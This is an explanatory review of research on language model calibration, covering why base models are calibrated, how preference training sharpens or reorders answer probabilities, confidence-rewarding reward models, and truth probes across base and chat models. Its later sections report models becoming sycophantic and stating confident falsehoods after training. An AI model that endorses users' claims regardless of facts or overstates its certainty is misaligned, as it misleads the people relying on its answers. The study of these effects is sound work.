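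The assumption in the second step comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), which also proved an earlier form of the theorem for predictions with two outcomes. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) adds a guarantee for models that minimise the loss together with a penalty on large parameters. Large language models do not reach an exact minimum, so these results make the assumption plausible but do not establish it. Common practice also supports the assumption, because language model developers stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas image classifier developers often train past that point to improve accuracy. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, this difference is why some image classifiers are badly overconfident while all the base models they tested were calibrated when answering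 directly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simpler argument for much the same conclusion. They take all the strings that a model gives more than a certain probability and multiply those probabilities by a common factor. When the factor is one, the slope of the loss with respect to it equals in size the gap between the model's total probability for these strings and their actual share of the training distribution. Training should close this gap in any model flexible enough to learn the rescaling. Their result uses a single cut-off and applies to strings, so it guarantees less than semantic calibration.

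### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues summarize their theory with the rule of thumb that a model trained on next-token loss should be calibrated if it could easily learn to state its own distribution over answers when given only the question. They tested the theory's predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to give a bare answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). For each question, they sampled 50 responses and defined the model's confidence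 as the share that gave the most common answer.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with less than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, show the pattern in an extreme form:

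| Version | Bare answer | Full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| Instruct | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The 0.951 figure may largely reflect the model's trouble with the required format, since a model can be that overconfident only if almost all its answers are wrong.

The theory applies to training on next-token loss, which includes SFT. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, though it doesn't rule it out. To separate these methods, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT (Zephyr-7B-SFT) and one with SFT followed by DPO (Zephyr-7B-DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This suggests that answering as an assistant does not destroy calibration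 by itself, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise traces the problem to the training algorithm and not to the chat format. But a single lineage is weak evidence, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is broader than this comparison supports, since SFT is one of those procedures.

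Chain-of-thought reasoning affects calibration even in base models. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the steps, so the condition for calibration fails. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. If 30 of the 50 answers agree, confidence is 0.6, while accuracy on such questions may be close to 1. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a chat model that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of post-training and reasoning.

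Reasoning can also improve calibration. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and found that reasoning improved the calibration of confidence based on repeated sampling in all 16 combinations of model and dataset it compared. For the instruction-tuned Gemma3-4B on a visual mathematics test, the ECE fell from 0.521 to 0.268. The calibration of confidence based on token probabilities got worse in most settings. Reasoning also improved calibration for the instruct version of Qwen3-14B, as the table shows. A likely explanation is that reasoning makes a model's sampled answers more varied, which improves calibration if the model was overconfident but worsens it if the model was already calibrated.

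The most direct test of the theory measured how well models could learn to predict their own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, Nakkiran and colleagues trained one small add-on module per answer style, using GSM8K questions paired with the model's own answers. Calibration error was low when the module closely reproduced the model's answer distribution and high when it did not. Training the modules requires no answer key, so the method can forecast calibration even when the correct answers are unknown. However, the test covered only 15 cases on one dataset, and the poor predictions all came from chain-of-thought prompts, except when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test is good evidence that reasoning breaks the mechanism, but weaker evidence that self-prediction explains finer differences between models.

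### Calibrated to the data

In the theorem, an answer is correct if it matches the one in the data. On a benchmark, that is the answer in the key, but in pretraining it is whatever the writer put next. The two usually agree on trivia, because most pages that name the capital of France name the right city. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are broad enough for models to behave as if they had been trained on the benchmark questions. Their results suggest that this assumption is reasonable for ordinary questions, but it fails where a falsehood is common in the data.

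Suppose 70% of the web pages that answer the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis say it does, and 30% say it is harmless. A model that assigns 70% probability to the arthritis answer has an expected loss of 0.61 nats on those pages, the lowest possible without further clues about who is writing. If it instead assigned 5%, as a reader of the medical literature might, its loss would be 2.11 nats. Next-token training would therefore push the model from 5% towards 70%. At 70%, it would be perfectly calibrated to what the pages say but would overestimate the chance that cracking knuckles causes arthritis.

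Controlled experiments support this for systematic errors. When a consistent false rule outnumbered the correct one 60% to 40% in Krestnikov's training data, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80% to 20%, they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had less influence. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one a probability of 36%, above its 20% share of the data. Models would have little of this protection against consistent errors like the knuckle myth.

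Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight larger models on false documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the false option 95.8–100% of the time when asked about the fact directly. But in a game whose decisions depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on truthful documents. A person who believed the documents would presumably have acted on them more often. So even when a model gives an answer a high probability, it may not rely on that answer elsewhere.

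TruthfulQA is the obvious place to look for confident errors in existing models. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test it, but they say they would expect different behaviour there, because a collection of misconceptions is not a typical sample of the questions in pretraining data. A model can be calibrated across a broad set of questions and still make large errors on a subset chosen for being misleading. When Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to true and false reference answers, no model did significantly better than random guessing. Larger models were also less truthful, whereas the calibration of base models did not vary with size. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

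*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found a related pattern on ordinary factual questions. When models fail to recall a fact, their wrong answers tend to be people, places or things that are more popular than the correct answer or that appear more often alongside the subject of the question. Average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.765. We would expect this if models used associations in the training text in place of knowledge.

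Sampling a model repeatedly does little to detect a misconception, because most of its answers will agree. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was between 0.55 and 0.60 in four models, barely above guessing, while probes on the same models' activations reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its activations. The activations may therefore contain information about misconceptions that the model's answers do not reveal. But the probes were trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers and scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets, so they may have learned features of that benchmark's misconceptions rather than a general sign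 of falsehood.

Even if its training data contained no falsehoods, a calibrated base model would still generate some. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. As Kalai and colleagues explain, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect a base model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. When a birthday is rare in the data, the model spreads its probability over many dates but states only one when it generates text. The low probability it gives that date is appropriate, but a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell that the probability was low.

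A system that models only text can therefore be well calibrated, as long as the text is mostly right and the system can anticipate its own answers. Calibration does show that a model's probabilities reflect more than wording, since they carry over from single words to full sentences and separate questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. But where writers are reliable, estimating what a writer would say and estimating what is true give the same numbers, so no calibration test can distinguish them. The two estimates differ on claims like the knuckle myth, where next-token training favours what a writer would say.

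## How preference training changes answer probabilities

Preference training rewards a model for giving good answers, so the model earns the most reward by almost always giving the answer most likely to be right, whether that chance is 60% or 95%. This is the main reason post-trained models tend to be overconfident. Training can distort answer probabilities in two ways that researchers rarely separate. It may *sharpen* them, exaggerating the gaps between answers but keeping their order, or it may *reorder* them, moving a less probable answer to the top. A simple correction can largely undo sharpening but not reordering. The evidence for sharpening is strong, but there is less on reordering, which can make a model more or less truthful depending on which answers are rewarded.

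### What a reward does to a probability

RLHF does not maximise reward alone. Developers also penalise the new model for drifting away from the old one, usually the SFT version, because a model that only chased reward could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, write out the full objective. Leaving aside an extra term for predicting pretraining text, training maximises the following for each prompt $x$:

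$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old model, $\pi$ is the new one, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible new model, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward and substituting the result into the objective gives

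$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. Ideal training therefore multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

If the reward depends only on which answer a response gives, the formula multiplies the probability of every wording of an answer by the same factor, so it also holds for answer probabilities. The calibration theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues uses the same kind of reweighting. Next-token training encourages reweighting answers only when this brings confidence closer to accuracy, whereas preference training encourages it whenever it increases reward. Real training may not reach the optimum, but the formula shows the direction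 in which the reward tends to shift answer probabilities.

### Sharpening

Suppose that a calibrated base model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that the reward for each answer equals its chance of being right. A reward of one point for a correct answer works out like this on average, across all the questions where the model is split 70 to 30. At the optimum, the odds in favour of the first answer become

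$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{(0.7-0.3)/\beta}$$

The answer's probability rises to about 0.78 with $\beta=1$ and to about 0.99 with $\beta=0.1$. The answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident by about 8 or 29 percentage points, respectively. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the effect in any actual model.

The cause is that expected reward is linear in the answer's probability. If the model gives its first answer with probability $p'$, its expected reward is $0.7p'+0.3(1-p')$, or $0.3+0.4p'$. This rises until $p'$ reaches 1, and only the KL penalty keeps training from pushing $p'$ all the way there. The next-token loss is lowest at exactly 0.7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes overconfidence after training on checkable tasks to a right-or-wrong reward that is the same for an answer at 51% as for one at 99%. That is true of any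 single answer, but over many attempts a model gets more reward if it gives its best guess 99% of the time than if it gives it 51% of the time, so training with this reward pushes the model towards sharper probabilities.

For any starting probability $p$, the change in this example is

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

Near even odds, $2p-1$ is about half of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so training multiplies the log odds by roughly $1+\frac{1}{2\beta}$. This is much like changing the *temperature*, a setting that developers use to make a model's output more or less varied. A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. For two answers, this divides the log odds by $T$, so a temperature of $1+\frac{1}{2\beta}$ should roughly reverse the sharpening. At $\beta=1$ this temperature is 1.5, which brings 0.78 back to 0.70. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 6,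 which brings 0.99 back to 0.69. The approximation is worse for answers that were nearly certain before training. At $\beta=0.1$, an answer that started at 0.95 ends up at 0.88 after the temperature change.

When the reward comes from comparisons, training can have exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature. Reward models are usually based on the assumption that if a share $q$ of raters prefers one answer to another, the difference in reward is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. If $q$ equals the base model's probability for that answer, training to the optimum multiplies the log odds by exactly $1+\frac{1}{\beta}$. DPO is based on the same assumption and has the same optimum. If all the raters prefer the same answer, the difference in reward has no upper limit, and even the optimum puts all the probability on that answer.

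### Reordering

Now suppose, again only as an illustration, that the reward measures what raters find convincing. On the knuckle question, a base model gives a probability of 0.6 to the true answer, that the habit is harmless, and 0.4 to the false answer, that it causes arthritis. Most raters grew up with the myth, so the true answer earns a reward of 0.3 and the false one 0.7. With $\beta=0.2$, training lowers the odds of the true answer from 1.5 to $1.5\,e^{-2}$, or about 0.2, and its probability falls to 0.17. The table shows how the results of both examples depend on the strength of the penalty.

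| $\beta$ | Reward follows accuracy: top answer, from 0.70 | Reward follows raters' beliefs: true answer, from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Changing the temperature cannot correct this, because a higher temperature raises the true answer's probability towards 0.5 but never past it, and a lower one reduces it towards zero. Dividing each answer's probability by the factor that training applied would correct it in principle, but that requires knowing the reward for each answer, including where the raters were wrong.

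The same process can also correct a misconception. Suppose the base model gives the true answer a probability of 0.4, and raters who know the medical evidence approve of the true answer at 0.7 and the false one at 0.3. Training with the same penalty of 0.2 then raises the true answer's probability to 0.83. Preference training could therefore make a model more truthful about common myths by reordering its answers.

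Sharpening doesn't change which answer ranks first, so if the accuracy of a model's top answers changes, training must have reordered some answers. If adjusting a single temperature corrects the model's calibration, that suggests sharpening, but it is weaker evidence. A temperature could still match average confidence to accuracy if training replaced some correct top answers with wrong ones and an equal number of wrong ones with correct ones.

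### Early measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known figures. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base version of GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. On a separate collection of exams, the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. We would expect sharpening to worsen calibration in this way without changing accuracy.

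The result was different on TruthfulQA, where the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at choosing true answers over popular falsehoods, but the post-trained version was much better. For accuracy to rise, post-training must have moved some true answers above false ones in probability. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may be due to the model having seen them.

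The amount of overconfidence also varied greatly between models of that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The two models are different generations rather than different stages of training, but the comparison shows that similar probabilities can correspond to very different accuracy in different models.

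*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) provides the earliest evidence that the damage is mostly sharpening. It found that models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless appeared very badly calibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. Finding one temperature that works for all three is harder than fitting a separate one to each. In the sharpening example, a temperature of 2.5 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about one third, although we can't infer much about the actual penalty from this because rewards have no natural scale. The paper also cites earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models behaved much like a base model at a lower temperature. It describes its calibration test as a quick experiment and warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that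 a temperature can't reverse.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict these results, because it found that RLHF did little harm to calibration. The study fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on example responses for three passes over the data, then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the damage came from the fine-tuning, and PPO added no significant error, even after three passes. Fine-tuning did more damage with Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, than with conversations written by volunteers.

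The design of the experiment may explain this. The PPO stage began with a model that fine-tuning had already made overconfident, so there was less calibration left to lose. The PPO stage also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights. LoRA alone limited the damage to calibration in the fine-tuning experiments, so the PPO run may not have changed the model much.

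The damage from fine-tuning may come from repeated passes over a small dataset, which can lower the loss on the training examples while raising it on new text. This could explain why, in Zhu and colleagues' results on MMLU, the model trained on volunteers' conversations was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass and then quickly got worse. SFT did much less harm in the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, where the large error appeared after DPO. Either stage seems able to cause overconfidence, depending on the data and how far training goes.

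Li and colleagues measured accuracy instead of calibration. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 examples from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, first with SFT on the preferred responses and then with PPO or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions fell by an average of 25%, whereas GPT-4's accuracy rose. The drop looks like harmful reordering, but SFT caused most of it, so it is not clear evidence about the effect of rewards. The researchers also ran each test five times and reported the variation, which suggests that the models sampled their answers. If so, sharpening alone could lower accuracy on TruthfulQA, because a model whose top answer is a popular falsehood would give that answer more often.

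The models were also small. Zhu and colleagues found that Pythia models scored barely above chance on MMLU, so changes in their multiple-choice answers may have more to do with handling the format than with facts. The preference data may matter as well, because raters can judge whether a response is helpful and harmless without checking its factual claims. Developers who want a truthful model can ask raters to check those claims.

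### Measurements on newer models

More recent studies cover more models, and they confirm that post-training usually makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, it tested each chat model both with and without the markers that normally set off the user's turn from the assistant's. These ECE figures count the probabilities of all four options, not just the top one:

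| Model | Base | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat format | Accuracy, base → chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
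| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points of calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. In each family, the smaller chat model was more poorly calibrated than the larger one, but the base models showed no such pattern. Accuracy rose in every case, so a loss of accuracy does not explain the overconfidence. The gains also mean that post-training changed some of the top answers, mostly for the better, or at least made the models better at answering in this format.

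Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether adjusting the temperature can still correct the miscalibration in *BaseCal*. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its response and fitted the temperature using labelled answers. They also gave each chat model's response to its base model and used the base model's probabilities as the confidence. The table gives the ECE for each method.

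| Chat model | Test | Its own confidence | After temperature repair | Base model's confidence in the same response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Olmo 2 7B | MMLU | 0.247 | 0.171 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.257 | 0.226 | 0.039 |

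For Llama 3.1, adjusting a single temperature removes most of the calibration error, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues. On MMLU, it helps Olmo 2 much less and Qwen2.5 almost not at all, even though the base models' confidence in the same responses is well calibrated. Post-training must therefore have done something more complicated to these two models than sharpen every answer equally. It may have changed the ranking of some answers, or sharpened the probabilities on some questions much more than on others. A single temperature could not fully correct either change.

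Tan and colleagues found that every post-training stage they examined in Olmo 2 worsened calibration. Part of the apparent decline comes from their measure, average token probability, which depends on wording as well as on the answer. A model that learns to phrase all its replies in the same way will appear more confident even if its answer probabilities stay the same.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not fix miscalibration either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding reasoning models only for correctness left the confidence they state in words miscalibrated.

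There is little public information about calibration in the leading models of 2026. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports released with nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports gave calibration results, although they covered dozens of other tests. The review was not exhaustive, but it suggests that developers have not followed the GPT-4 report in publishing such results. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect of post-training themselves, because they would need access to each model's base version. The conclusions about preference training therefore rest on open models that are smaller and older than the systems most people now use.

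### Rewards for sounding sure

The sharpening example assumed a reward that follows accuracy, but reward models also respond to how much confidence a response expresses. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, showed this with RewardBench, a collection of paired responses in which one is labelled as better. They appended a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the response was the worse of its pair. When the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than without scores.

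Chat models appear to learn this preference. When asked to rate their confidence in answers to common-sense questions, models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, while their SFT versions gave a wider range. In further tests on six datasets, standard PPO generally made answers more accurate but stated confidence less informative and less well calibrated.

These results concern stated confidence, but rewarding confident wording can also change answer probabilities, because it favors answers that tend to be worded confidently. People who repeat the knuckle myth often state it flatly, whereas a careful doctor might say that studies have found no clear link. If the true answer always came with such hedges and the myth never did, a bonus of 0.4 for flat wording would have the same effect as the raters' false beliefs in the reordering example, even if no rater believed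 the myth.

Leng and colleagues also tested two remedies. One adjusts the reward during training:

$$r'=r+2\,(r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it states 0.1. The signs reverse for a response one point below average. The other remedy retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with standard PPO.

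Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to cause overconfidence. However, both methods rely on existing judgements of which responses are good. If a reward model scores a persuasive falsehood above average, the adjusted reward will encourage the model to state it confidently.

Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance also encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks work this way, and they propose penalising confident errors. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

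Training can make a model evade questions less often without changing the relative probabilities of its answers. If a model answers "yes" 45% of the time, "no" 15% of the time and evades the question the other 40%, removing the evasions while keeping the same ratio of "yes" to "no" raises "yes" to 75%. Hofweber and colleagues' measure gives 75% both before and after the change. Some of the apparent increase in confidence could therefore be a greater willingness to answer.

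### Falling entropy during training

At the optimum, a reward that is the same for every answer leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, because it scales them all by the same factor. In practice, training can still make a model more confident. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) traces this to how models represent text. The final layer scores every possible next token using a single list of activations called the feature vector. Feature vectors from different texts tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

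When training raises a token's score in one context, it tends to raise that token's score in other contexts. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so the tokens it already gives high probability appear most often. As long as the rewards are positive, each of these examples makes already likely tokens more likely. Another part of the update, which depends on how the feature vectors change, can distinguish better between contexts.

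Tomihari trained Pythia 2.8B with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and measured the entropy of the first token of its responses. This entropy, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer options, fell steadily throughout the reinforcement learning. After one round of training on data split by reward, it averaged 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. Some of that gap may have existed beforehand, but Tomihari takes it as evidence that the model's probabilities became more concentrated mainly where rewards were high. If so, a single temperature would overcorrect some questions and undercorrect others, which could help explain the failed corrections that Tan and colleagues saw.

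The entropy of a first token is an imperfect guide to confidence in an answer, because a model that learns to open every reply the same way will have low first-token entropy whatever it says next. But Tomihari found that whole responses also became more alike in both meaning and style, so training had evidently narrowed the range of content as well as the wording.

### Rewards for agreeing

Raters may also prefer responses that agree with them, which can make a model *sycophantic*, meaning that it endorses what the user says regardless of the facts. Li and colleagues found signs of this after training models on general preference data. The models' rate of agreement with statements expressing stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more likely to accept users' claims. As with TruthfulQA, most of the change came from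 SFT.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers damages its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, giving it one point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, taking one away for contradicting it, and adding up to half a point for confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.38$), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in the title.

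Sahoo then applied matrix scaling, which is more flexible than temperature scaling and can also change how the answer options rank. This reduced the ECE to 0.060 for the original model, 0.042 for the sycophantic one and 0.037 for a control model with ordinary fine-tuning on trivia. Sahoo interprets the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. But the original model had no sycophantic training and still had a higher ECE than both, so the comparison does not support that conclusion.

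The experiment may have been unable to detect the effect. The training rewarded agreement with a user's opinion, but the MMLU questions didn't include one, so the optimum was for the model to leave its answers unchanged. A better test would measure calibration when the user has suggested an answer. The training may also have been too light, since the model corrected the planted answer in two of the three examples that Sahoo examined beforehand. Sahoo attributes this resistance to instruction tuning, which suggests that the study's "base model" was a chat model.

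### Greater sensitivity to wording

Sharpening can also make a model's answers more sensitive to wording. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 under one phrasing of a question and 0.4 under another. If training multiplies the log odds by six, as it roughly does in the sharpening example at $\beta=0.1$, these become 0.92 and 0.08, so the model now gives confident, opposite answers to the two phrasings. Averaging over the phrasings gives 0.5, which is a fairer measure of how well the model can answer the question.

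Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found this pattern in Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each question, either all from one phrasing or two from each of six paraphrases, and used the variation among the answers to predict whether the model was right. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions as a percentage.

| Questions | Model | One phrasing | Six paraphrases |
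|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Base | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Natural Questions | Chat | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to the base model but recovered about half of what the chat model had lost. With two paraphrases per question, differences between phrasings accounted for 38% of the chat model's variation on TriviaQA, compared with 34% of the base model's. On Natural Questions, the shares were 32% and 26%. Cox and colleagues conclude that base models respond to what a question means, and that post-training may make their answers depend more on its exact wording.

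The AUROC results do not prove that post-training destroyed information about which answers are right. If an answer has a probability of 0.7, all 12 samples will agree on about one in 70 such questions. If sharpening raises the probability to 0.99, they will agree about nine times in ten, and the question will usually look the same as one on which the base model was nearly certain. The model's exact probabilities for the two questions may still differ, but 12 samples are too few to show it.

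How likely a chat model is to call an answer true also depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gave chat models a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability that they would call the answer true. On average, this probability was 0.16 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error by about 10 percentage points, with no further training.

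## Truth probes compared across base, fine-tuned and chat models

Post-training can distort a model's answer probabilities without changing its internal truth signal. Researchers test whether the signal changes by applying truth probes to a base model and to the fine-tuned and chat models built from it. For simple factual statements, the truth direction is much the same in all of them. Its relation to other things the model represents, such as a user's opinion, changes more. However, the main transfer test between models used no negated statements, so it can't show whether the shared direction tracks truth or text likelihood.

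### The direction for simple facts

Du and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two models built from it: Meta's instruct model and an SFT model from Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. Neither of these was trained from the other, so comparing them does not show what later training adds to SFT. The researchers also compared the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B. They dropped a Mistral SFT model from the probe tests because it did no better than guessing on these datasets.

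They found each model's truth direction by the difference-in-means method, using the last token of each statement at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. According to their appendix, the models read bare statements at this step. Only the steering experiments used four-shot prompts, in which four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE precede the test statement. (The main text describes four-shot prompts for both.)

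The directions from the three Llama models had high cosine similarity. For the transfer test, the researchers trained a probe on five of six datasets and measured its accuracy on the sixth. The table gives the results for Llama as percentages.

| Test statements | Base model, own probe | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
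| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Average | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

The base model's probe always scored within four points of the chat model's probe, and slightly higher on average. In Mistral, the largest gap was 4.7 points, again in favour of the base probe. Post-training evidently preserved whatever property separates these statements.

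On the city statements, the base probe's accuracy rose from 81.1% in the base model to 95.9% in the instruct model. Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along the existing direction, or it may have shifted all the activations relative to the probe's cut-off, which would change the accuracy but not the order of the scores. An AUROC would distinguish these explanations, but Du and colleagues report only accuracy.

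They then tested whether the direction affects what the models write. They added it to the activations at layers 8 to 12 in Llama to make the model label false statements TRUE, and subtracted it to make the model label true statements FALSE. For false statements, the effect is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\tilde P^- - P^-}{1-P^-}$$

where $P^-$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$ before the shift and $\tilde P^-$ is the average after it. An effect of 1 would mean complete certainty in the wrong label. If the shift moves the average from −0.8 to 0.6, for example, the effect is 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78. The instruct model's own directions had effects of 0.62 to 0.88 and the base model's had effects of 0.66 to 0.90, with a difference of at most 0.04 on any dataset.

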